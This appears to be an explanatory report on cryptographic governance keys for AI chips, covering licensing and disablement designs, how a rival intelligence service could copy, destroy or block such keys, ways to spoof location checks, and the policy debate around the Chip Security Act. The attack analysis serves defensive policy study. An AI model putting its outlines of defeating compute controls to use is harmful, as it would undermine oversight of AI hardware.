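# AI Chip Governance Keys as Targets for Intelligence Services in Great-Power Conflict

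## What an AI chip governance key is and what its holder can do

An AI chip governance key is a secret cryptographic key whose holder can permit, restrict or stop the use of the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI systems. Researchers have published several designs for controlling chips this way, but there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed one. Governed chips are those that such a key could control. The key would not affect older chips or chips that a rival country makes for itself.

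These keys attract interest because the chips are important. Training a leading AI system can take thousands of them, and a handful of companies in a few countries make the best ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why governments find computing power easier to control than data or algorithms: large facilities use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, and officials can count the operations a chip performs. Chips are harder to control once they leave the seller. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers still get them there. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the smuggling indisputable.

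A governance key would let an authority control AI chips after they are sold. The authority could cut off a stolen batch of chips while keeping approved data centres running, or halt AI work much more widely in an emergency. A rival state's intelligence service would want the key for the control it gives. How much that matters depends on what the service could do with the key, which varies a good deal with the kind of key and the design of the chip.

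### Signatures, keys and firmware

Governance keys work through digital signatures. A signer generates a matched pair of very large numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The public key cannot be used to produce signatures, so it is safe to publish.

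The manufacturer builds a public key into a governed chip, and the authority keeps the matching private key under guard elsewhere. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets out the most detailed design of this kind, with the public key fixed in the chip's wiring. An owner who cuts the chip open and scans it finds no secret, because the authority holds the private key, which is the one worth stealing.

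An AI chip governance key can be a licensing key, which signs the approvals a chip needs to keep working, or a disablement key, which signs orders to stop or slow a chip. One authority might hold both, but a thief could do very different things with each.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions, also uses signatures. Under secure boot, a chip will not start unless the manufacturer has signed its firmware. Rollback protection adds a counter that can only go up, so an owner cannot reinstall an old version that lacks a newer restriction. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) relies on both features for an earlier design that puts the licensing rule in firmware, where a software update could add it to chips that customers already own. The manufacturer's signing key must then also be kept secret, because anyone who has it could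 sign firmware that leaves the rule out.

### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is a signed approval, limited by time or usage, without which a chip stops or slows down. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compared it to the product licence that unlocks paid software and noted that some commercial hardware already works this way.

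Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across as many as 10,000 small circuits on each chip, which the paper calls security blocks. Every block runs through the same cycle on its own:

1. At power-on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random number 128 binary digits long.
2. The chip sends the number out to the authority, probably by way of the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its licensing key and returns the result, which is the operating licence.
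4. The block checks the signature against the public key in its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops working until a new licence arrives.

An owner cannot use a licence twice, because each licence works only with the random number that the authority signed, and the block generates a new number each time. Petrie calculates that after 36 trillion licences, roughly what a million chips might use in five years, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about one in ten trillion trillion.

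The large number of blocks protects against physical attack. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data left or right. To run the chip without a licence, an owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. A signature-checking circuit takes about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need some 400 million transistors. That is only about 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that a circuit needs extra area to resist an attacker who measures its power use or disturbs its voltage, and Petrie's figure seems to leave little room for that.

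A chip of this kind stops working when it does not receive a newly signed license. Petrie chose this design, a dead man's switch, because no signal can reliably reach a stolen chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. The lawful holder of the key can therefore stop chips simply by declining to sign. A technical fault in the licensing system, or an enemy's interference with it, has the same effect on the chip as a refusal.

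The 2024 firmware version differs in ways that matter to an attacker. Its licence is a small file that states which chip it is for, how many clock cycles the chip may run, and an ID number that the chip records to prevent reuse. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week of continuous running at the clock speeds of current AI chips. An owner can store several of these files in advance. In the 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that restarts needs a new allowance from the authority immediately.

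Other proposals change what happens when a licence runs out. RAND, an American policy research organisation, described a scheme called offline licensing. Ansari reports that it would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its computing performance, and likens it to Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to switch on features already present in a processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents offline licensing as a future tool, for use if the risks of AI come to warrant it or when governments deal with buyers they trust less.

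*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that inspects everything going in and out. The second processor could enforce detailed rules, such as requiring a licence only for training runs above a certain size. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed new firmware at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. The chip's owner alone might have the power to set the rules, or a group of states might hold it jointly.

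With a direct "off" order, unlike in all these schemes, the chip would run by default and stop only when it received a message signed with a disablement key. The published designs include little of this kind. Ansari lists remote disablement, but mostly means the refusal to renew a licence, and Petrie's 2025 design has no disablement key at all. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues do include a mechanism that can destroy a chip by blowing microscopic fuses when somebody breaks into the enclosure, but they keep it separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger it remotely. However, their design also has updatable rules, and whoever can sign a rule change could presumably sign one that stops the chip. The key for rule changes would therefore work as a disablement key, whatever its official purpose.

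### Four things an intruder might do

An intruder inside a system like this could shut down a rival's governed chips by destroying the licensing keys, blocking the delivery of licences, or obtaining a disablement key. The intruder could also copy a licensing key, but that would not shut down the chips.

Copying a licensing key lets the intruder sign as many valid licences as it likes. A state that holds smuggled or stolen chips could then run them without permission. The chips in the victim's own data centres are unaffected, because a licence in Petrie's 2025 design can only add to an allowance, and the authority can keep signing with its own copy of the key. But the victim loses control over the chips the thief possesses, possibly for good, because the public key is part of the wiring and the authority cannot change it on chips that have left the factory. Petrie suggests using different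 keys for different batches of chips to limit the loss. In the firmware version, a signed update could install a new public key, but a smuggler would have no reason to install the update.

One possible exception involves the 2024 firmware, which accepts only a licence whose ID number is higher than any the chip has used before. A thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number, and a chip that loaded it would then reject every later genuine licence. Petrie's list of attacks does not include this one. The attack would require access to the victim's machines as well as the key, and limiting how far the number may jump would make it much harder. It therefore looks more like a flaw in an early draft than a general property of licensing keys.

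If an intruder instead destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, nobody could sign a new licence, and chips would halt once they used up their allowances. Petrie describes the loss as permanent. A replacement private key would not match the public key in the chips' wiring. With firmware licensing, the manufacturer could recover by issuing an update with a new public key. The standard protection is to keep encrypted backups in several places, inside hardware security modules, which are devices that sign messages without revealing the key they hold. However, each additional copy must also be guarded against theft. Petrie's remedy for theft is quorum signing, in which at least k of n separate key holders must sign before an approval is valid.

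An intruder can block licences without a key by attacking the network between the chips and the authority, or the servers that issue the licences, and waiting for the chips' allowances to run out. The chips recover once they receive licences again. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, to give engineers time to restore the connection, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. A courier could work because the outgoing random numbers amount to only about 10 kilobytes.

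Long licences protect data centres against an interruption in supply, but they also delay the authority when it needs to stop a dangerous training run. Petrie treats stockpiling licences as a way for owners to evade control, and would have regulators demand proof that old licences are gone before issuing more. Yet a stockpile would also help an owner keep chips running if a foreign intelligence service cut the supply. In the 2025 design, an attacker who cut the supply could shorten the wait for licences to run out by interrupting the electricity, because each chip would restart with an allowance of zero.

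A disablement key would give an intruder the most direct power. The intruder could sign a stop order and send it at any time, without waiting for the chips' existing allowance to run out, and could pick its targets if orders named particular chips. The order would have to reach the chips, so an operator who suspected an attack could keep them running by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks. Disconnection would not protect chips that depend on licences, because they would soon stop without new ones. Recovery from a false stop order would depend on whether the design let a later order reverse it, and no published design is detailed enough to settle that.

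Petrie's 2025 paper concentrates on opponents who have chips and want to unlock them. The primary threat is a secret billion-dollar project not run by a state, and the more ambitious one is a state with physical access to the chips. In a conflict between great powers, the opponent that matters most is a foreign intelligence service that wants to stop chips, and it would not need physical access to them. Petrie does require that nobody be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work, and covers key deletion and network disruption, but only in a few lines, compared with a long list of physical attacks.

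### Preparation and timing in a conflict

States often gain hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime so that they can disrupt them later, a practice called pre-positioning. A service would have pre-positioned itself if it found every backup of a licensing key and planted software to erase them all on command. Every chip would work normally until it gave the command. Erasing the keys at the start of a war would be a disabling first strike, which means shutting down a rival's chips at or before the start of a conflict to gain from acting first.

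Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Suppose two states each have hidden access to the other's licensing system, and each expects to lose that access once the other discovers it. If a shutdown would do serious harm, both have a reason to act early, and each knows that the other does too. That reason is much weaker if the chips would be running again within hours, or if neither side's armed forces depend on them. So the speed of a shutdown and the recovery time matter as much as whether an intruder can get in.

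The nearest comparison for a governance key is nuclear command and control, the set of people, sensors and communications through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Like a licensing system, it has to carry genuine orders even under attack and reject false ones.

AI could strain crisis stability even if nobody built a governance key. Petrie and colleagues mention that a state about to fall far behind in AI might take military action to prevent it. They propose their system partly to reduce that danger, by letting rivals verify each other's claims or approve each other's largest training runs.

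### What exists in late 2026

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" means production systems or working prototypes exist. "Near-term" means the remaining work is engineering rather than basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is a concept with no clear way to build it. Where sources conflicted, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

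| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Reporting and registration rules for large training runs | Currently deployable |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term |
| Remote checks and licensing that build on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| The same, secure against a state with physical access to the chips | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
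| Licensing of computation enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Training runs that start only when several parties have signed | Speculative |

Many of the components are already on sale. The H100 has secret keys that NVIDIA fuses into it at manufacture, secure boot, counters that track how much work it does, and remote attestation, which lets the chip send a signed report on its state. Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's product documents that the H100 had every feature the firmware design strictly needed, and estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. The main weakness is physical security. NVIDIA designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and Ansari notes that they do not protect the chip from someone with physical access to it. CNAS estimated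 in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the technology, and Ansari cites a further four years for hardened chips to become widespread.

No licensing key or disablement key covering a whole country's AI chips is known to be in use as of December 2026. The best evidence is that Ansari lists embedded off-switches and remote disablement among mechanisms that lack working prototypes. Chip makers also deny having such a power. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* stated that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". NVIDIA has foreign customers to reassure, so it would say this whether or not it were true, and public sources cannot rule out a secret capability. The closest existing equivalents are the keys vendors use to sign firmware, which are meant to keep chips secure and up to date, not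 to license their use.

Companies and legislators are building something closer to a verification-only system, which can verify where a chip is or what it is doing but gives nobody the power to disable it. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. CSET judged that location checks of this general type were affordable, though not cheap, and had significant shortcomings that policymakers had neglected. Congress has also moved towards verification. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is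 Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill Foster cosponsors that was still under consideration in mid-November 2026, is about tracking where chips are.

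## The case against any power to disable chips remotely

Some chip companies and policy researchers hold that nobody should build a governance key that can stop chips, however good the reason for wanting one. The argument in its strongest form runs as follows:

1. A key that could stop much of a country's AI computing would be worth almost any effort to a rival state.
2. Nobody can guard a secret for ever against a major state that is willing to make that effort.
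3. Once a rival has the key, engineers cannot quickly repair the chips that obey it, because the matching public key is part of the silicon.
4. The harm a rival could do in the meantime outweighs the good the power would do in its rightful owner's hands.
5. Therefore nobody should create the power.

The argument needs its fourth premise, which critics often leave unstated. Governments keep other secrets that rivals badly want, including the codes that authorise nuclear weapons, because they think the benefit is worth the risk.

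The argument can hold even if theft is uncertain, because a small yearly risk adds up over the working life of a chip. If, for illustration, a rival had a 5% chance of getting the key each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one success over ten years would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The premise about silicon holds for the wired-in public key of Petrie's 2025 design. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the time for a major chip redesign at two to three years, and customers would then have to buy and install the new chips. The premise is much weaker for firmware licensing, which an update can repair. A copied licensing key would not shut down the victim's chips, so the argument is strongest against disablement keys and against licensing keys that an intruder could destroy.

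### The industry's objections to mandated controls

NVIDIA's 2025 statement comes closest to this argument. The company published it soon after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible backdoors. It called a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a gift to hackers. It also appealed to defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that no single failure can bring down a system. A kill switch defeats this protection because whoever controls it can ignore the other layers. NVIDIA also cited Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that governments and companies hurried to fix after researchers found them. The law expects companies to fix such weaknesses, so NVIDIA saw no sense in creating one deliberately.

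Parts of NVIDIA's statement do not apply to the published proposals. NVIDIA wrote that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, but Petrie's design is public and only the private key is secret. NVIDIA also listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the products that use its processors, but proposals for governing AI mostly concern the chips in large data centres. The objection about a single point of failure still applies, because an attacker who holds the key can use the mechanism whether or not its design is secret.

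A second objection concerns customers more than spies. Castro raised it in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written in 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Responding to the licensing schemes from RAND and CNAS, Castro gave the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 chips and passes them to a Chinese firm. Under offline licensing, NVIDIA or the US government could refuse further licences and make the chips useless. Honest buyers would know that the same could happen to them. Castro cited American officials' alarm that China might remotely disable cars on American roads or cranes in American ports, and expected even close allies to react the same way to American chips.

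Castro was less hostile to another RAND idea, called fixed set, which limits how many chips can communicate with one another so that buyers cannot combine small batches into a supercomputer. A manufacturer could presumably set this limit before sale, so there would be no licensing key to steal. Some opponents of kill switches would evidently tolerate hardware restrictions that nobody could tighten remotely.

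The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group for American chip makers, went further in March 2026 by opposing the Chip Security Act, a bill about tracking chips. It said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The bill does not require a kill switch, so the SIA was objecting to compulsory controls in general. It worried mainly that rushed security features would undermine trust abroad in American chips.

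Some evidence supports that worry, though it comes from other products. CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have dropped or reconsidered plans to buy American F-35 fighter jets, partly because they feared American control through the aircraft's software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a part, so it is hard to judge how much that fear mattered. If chip buyers turned to other suppliers, governed chips would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power, which would make the key less useful for safety as well as less valuable to a thief.

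### The Clipper chip as a precedent

NVIDIA and CSIS both cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy split between two agencies so neither could use it alone. In governance-key terms, this was close to quorum signing that requires both of two key holders.

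The design had a flaw that its makers had missed. Each call began with a block of data that identified the key investigators should look up, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try false blocks until one passed the check, then make an encrypted call that the government could not read. Civil liberties groups and technology companies attacked the scheme, foreign firms advertised alternatives without a government key, and the government abandoned it.

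Clipper is good evidence that buyers dislike a product to which a government holds a key, and that specialists can overlook a serious mistake, but it is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would get the key. There is no public record of anyone stealing the Clipper keys, and the flaw Blaze found helped users escape the government's control. The equivalent for AI chips would be an owner who runs them without a licence. Past thefts of companies' signing keys are more relevant to the danger from a rival state. The harm would also differ, since a stolen Clipper key would have exposed private conversations, while an intruder in a licensing system could stop computers from working.

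### Checking chips without the power to stop them

Other opponents of kill switches would accept a verification-only system. One is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a group that works on catastrophic risks from AI. In *The Chip Security Act*, the fund quotes NVIDIA's slogan about backdoors, kill switches and spyware and replies that it does not want them either. It supports location checks, which would tell a company roughly where a chip is but could not slow the chip down, even if someone had moved it to a forbidden country.

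The method that the fund favours, ping-based location verification, relies on the travel time of a signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had earlier found such methods the most promising and thought that software alone could provide them fairly cheaply. In outline, a check works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
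2. The chip signs the number with a private key that it received at manufacture and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The time gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most about 100 × t kilometres away. The fund gives an accuracy of about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres, which would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre.

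According to CSIS, critics think smugglers could deceive location checks with proxies, private networks or artificial delays, especially where a state controls the network. These tricks work against systems that try to calculate a chip's exact position from several delays, but they are much less useful against a simple test of whether the chip is near a landmark. Extra delay only makes the chip look further away, and a proxy beside the landmark cannot sign the reply without the chip's private key. A slow reply proves little, since congestion or a roundabout route may have caused it. The more serious attack is to extract the private key, which today's chips do little to prevent, and put it on a machine near the landmark.

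The checks would be cheap by the industry's standards. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Designing a leading AI chip costs $500 million or more.

In September 2026, CSET published the most careful assessment of these checks, comparing them with inspections and other ways of locating chips. It judged each method by whether its results could be verified, how accurate and secure it was, and whether regulators could repeat it. Pings and physical inspections did best, and pings were more cost-effective as the number of chips grew. CSET recommended a central system of pings, with inspectors following up suspicious results. One body would know where every chip was supposed to be, even after several sales, and a certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts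 of interest.

CSET expects such a system only to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. CSIS notes that some data centres have no outside connection and that large operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply would not show that someone had smuggled a chip. The bill's sponsors conceded in a March 2026 letter, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, that "no tool is foolproof".

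Regulators also learn little about how a chip is used from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese developer can also rent computing power from a foreign cloud company without moving any chips. A dangerous training run in an approved data centre would pass every location check. A verification-only system could also report how much computation a training run used, or what data it used, as CNAS has proposed. Regulators would then know more about the danger, but they would still have to persuade or compel the operator to stop.

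### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put a version of the verification-only position into American law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June 2026 as an addition to the House defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to tell whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The department could choose among pings, on-site audits and statements from trusted American companies that control the chips. The rules would cover data-centre chips sent abroad but not chips in the United States. Location checks could not require physical changes to hardware.

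The amendment also contains the clause that matters most to opponents of kill switches. It provides that nothing in the Act may "be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

The clause's wording is weaker than the explicit ban that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes. It says that the Act does not order the department to require a kill switch. It does not forbid a company to build one, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other powers over exports. The Act would also let the department require enhanced mechanisms later, after studying methods that include ways to prevent unauthorised use. A court might well decide that the clause rules out a kill switch among those mechanisms, but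 the word "direct" leaves room to argue that the department may choose to require one without being ordered to. The concern is plausible because an earlier version told the department to assess whether mechanisms that slow or disable chips were needed, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March (WTFVote, *Chip Security Act*). By July, lawmakers were trying to add three measures on chip exports to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is one of the three. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the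 plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and expected congressional leaders to release the defence package within days. The package's final wording could differ from the June amendment, including on kill switches.

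Some supporters of controls want to go beyond location checks. According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that the planned bill on chip licences would follow in the new year. Such a law would mean creating licensing keys. A company that fears kill switches therefore has some reason to resist even a bill that does not require them.

### Replies to the case

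The most important reply is that verification works only if someone can punish those who refuse or fail it. The Chip Security Act would rely on the ordinary penalties of export law, such as fines, prosecution and the refusal of further sales. These penalties work against a company that wants to keep buying American chips, but they do little against a smuggler who has already been paid and have no effect on the chips already delivered. In the CNAS scheme that Castro criticised, operators who refused to report on their use of chips could lose their operating licences. Supporters of governance keys see this as an advantage because the penalty reaches the chips themselves.

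The Act may be weak even as a verification measure. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits need only be periodic, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with little notice so that nobody can move the evidence. The committee's March text required companies to tell the government when a check failed to rule out smuggling. Under the June amendment, the department's final rule "may include" such a requirement.

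Opponents of a shutdown power can answer that refusing future sales is a serious penalty while chips improve quickly and old ones lose their value. The penalty would be less serious for a state that makes good chips of its own. Aarne and Petrie have found that agreements between rival states may be more stable if they are based on verification rather than on a power to disable chips. That would weaken the case for insisting on technical penalties.

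Another reply is that chip makers have money at stake. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, and cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. Foster's account adds to the suspicion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said NVIDIA representatives responded to the idea of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". At the time, the SIA, to which NVIDIA belongs, was calling the bill's mechanisms potentially infeasible.

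Foster also said that the representatives never put anything in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. The account concerns location checks, so it does not show that NVIDIA thinks a kill switch would be safe. It may also reveal little new, since the fund quotes NVIDIA as having already called location software "technically feasible to develop". A company can also believe a feature is possible but doubt that it would be secure or catch many smugglers. The industry is also divided. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies backed the Act and predicted that it would increase sales. Commercial interest is a good reason to discount the industry's claims about cost and feasibility, but it does not affect whether a foreign service could steal a key.

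Location checks also add some places where an intruder might get in. CSIS warns that a chip that "calls home" gives attackers an opening for surveillance or sabotage. The fund replies that pings would use the secure channels through which chips already report on their state, and would need no new hardware. This avoids the worst feature of a kill switch, a flaw that nobody can repair, because a company can fix faulty software with an update. The software could still have faults, however, and the Act would require the Commerce Department, when it studies enhanced mechanisms, to consider whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities.

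The Act would let the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. A rival that broke into the location system could use that record to map data centres in allied countries. It could also interfere with the landmarks to make lawfully held chips appear to be missing, which would set off false investigations. Both would do real harm, but investigators would have time to discover the mistake before anyone lost computing power.

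Firmware updates are a harder problem for anyone who wants no remote power over chips, because manufacturers already hold the keys that sign them. Even if governance keys were rejected, a thief with one of these signing keys could sign an update that makes a chip useless. The main protection is that the operator of a data centre can usually decide when to install an update and can try it on a few machines first. Operators don't have this protection if their chips depend on an operating licence.

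## The case for a well-protected key

Supporters of governance keys reply that the danger comes from bad design, and that engineers can reduce it to an acceptable level. Designers can choose how many secrets an intruder would need, how many chips each secret controls, and how long chips keep running if they stop receiving licences. Opponents of any shutdown power instead treat the key as a single secret that a patient rival will eventually obtain. Supporters argue that the key only has to be hard enough to steal, and limited enough once stolen, that the expected harm stays below the benefit.

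*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through signed licences, treats custody of the signing key as a basic assumption of the whole system, because whoever holds the key is in practice the authority. The most concrete list of protections comes from Petrie's 2025 paper, which considers three attacks from outside the chip: deleting the keys, stealing them and disrupting the network. Petrie pairs each protection with the attack it should counter. Most of the protections also affect the other things an intruder might do, sometimes for the worse:

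| Protection | Copying a licensing key | Destroying the licensing keys | Blocking licences | Obtaining a disablement key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum signing | Hinders | Depends on the quorum | Depends on the quorum | Hinders |
| Tamper-resistant key storage | Hinders | Partly hinders | No effect | Hinders |
| Dispersed backups | Makes easier | Hinders | Little effect | Makes easier |
| Different keys for different batches of chips | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | No effect | Limits the harm |
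| Licences valid for days | No effect | Delays the harm | Hinders | No effect |
| Emergency delivery routes | No effect | No effect | Hinders | No effect |

### Quorum signing

Petrie mentions multi-signature, a version of quorum signing in which each of n holders has a separate private key and the chip accepts a message after counting k valid signatures. The alternative is a threshold signature, in which the holders have shares of one private key and compute a signature together without ever assembling the key, so the chip checks only one signature. Threshold signatures suit chips whose public key is hardwired, because the holders can replace their shares without changing the public key. A share stolen before the replacement will not work with the new ones.

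Under either method, an intruder has to compromise k holders to forge a signature. To stop the authority from signing, the intruder has to disable n − k + 1 of the n holders, which leaves fewer than k. Raising k therefore makes theft harder and sabotage easier.

Suppose there are five holders, and a rival has a 10% chance of compromising each one during the chips' working life, independently of the others. Suppose also that a rival who compromises a holder can both sign in that holder's name and destroy the holder's key. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The chance of compromising at least m of the five is the sum, for i from m to 5, of C(5, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(5−i), where C(5, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders from five. The results are:

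| Signatures required | Chance that a rival can sign | Chance that the authority can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With a single holder, both chances would be 10%, so a three-of-five quorum lowers both. Reducing either one further raises the other.

Threshold signatures can be even more secure if the holders renew their shares regularly. Suppose the 10% covers ten years, and the holders renew their shares and repair any damage every year. The rival must then compromise three holders within the same year, and the chance of that happening during the decade is only about 0.01%. This assumes that each renewal shuts the intruder out. An intelligence service would want pre-positioned access that lasts for years, and such access could survive the renewals.

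The best quorum depends on the kind of key. Theft of a licensing key lets a rival run smuggled chips, while loss of the key stops the owner's chips. An authority that worries most about a wartime shutdown might therefore let any two of the five issue licences, accepting an 8.1% chance of theft to reduce the chance of loss to 0.05%. Theft of a disablement key lets a rival stop chips, so for that key four or five signatures make more sense. An authority that worries most about a dangerous AI project would want the opposite settings, with licences that are hard to forge and stop orders that are easy to send, so no choice of quorum satisfies both worries.

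Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a partial solution. The chips would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them, but a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the rules already in force. One absent or hostile approver, probably a state or bloc, could then block new rules but could not stop the chips from working.

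If renewals need only a few approvers, those few could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly renew the old ones for their own data centres. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each approver's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so that an approver could not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Ansari found no prototype of a closely related idea, in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts. Ansari's open questions would also apply to licences: who should sign, how to manage the keys, how much delay approvals add, and what happens when a signatory does not answer.

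### Why the holders may not be independent

The 0.9% figure assumes that breaking into one holder does not make it easier to break into another. But holders might buy their equipment from the same supplier, run the same signing software, or rely on the same small group of qualified staff. Suppose there is an additional 2% chance that a rival finds a single flaw that lets it break into all five holders. The chance of theft with a three-of-five quorum then rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. With a five-of-five quorum, it rises from 0.001% to 2%.

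Adding more holders does little to reduce the risk from a shared flaw. If the authority needed five signatures out of nine, independent break-ins would succeed only 0.09% of the time, but the shared flaw would keep the total chance of theft above 2%.

An intelligence service would therefore look first for whatever the holders have in common. Separate operations against three well-guarded holders are expensive, and the discovery of one operation would alert the other holders. A single operation against a shared supplier avoids both problems.

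Five holders could buy from five different companies and still have the same weakness if all five companies followed the same technical standard. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

As a remedy, Petrie recommends filling each chip with security blocks of several independent designs that use different cryptographic algorithms. Aarne and Petrie consider a chip with two security processors, each made by a different bloc of countries, that would lock down if the processors disagreed. They think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they consider tolerable.

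Variety inside the chip is a good defence against an owner who wants to escape control, but it can make a shutdown easier to cause. If a chip locks down whenever its two processors disagree, a fault in either one is enough to stop it. Petrie's mixture of blocks could have a similar problem. Blocks with different algorithms would need licences from different keys, and the chip would produce faulty results if any of those keys were lost. In effect, the quorum would be all of the keys. Variety among the key holders avoids this problem if the quorum allows for some of them to fail.

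### Protected storage and backups

A hardware security module makes a key very hard to copy, but it cannot check whether a request from an authorised computer is legitimate. An intruder inside the authority's systems might therefore obtain valid signatures without possessing the key. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, opens with a remark by Brian Gladman on this kind of problem. Gladman wrote that it is fairly easy to build an encryption system that is secure when it works properly and people use it correctly, but still very hard to build one that stays secure when somebody misuses it or a part fails.

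The natural defence is to have people check each request before the module signs it. That is practical for a disablement key, which an authority might not use for years and could keep offline. It is much harder for a licensing key. Petrie's figure of 36 trillion licences for a million chips over five years means about 230,000 signatures a second. Nobody could review them individually, and each holder would probably need many modules with access to the key working in parallel.

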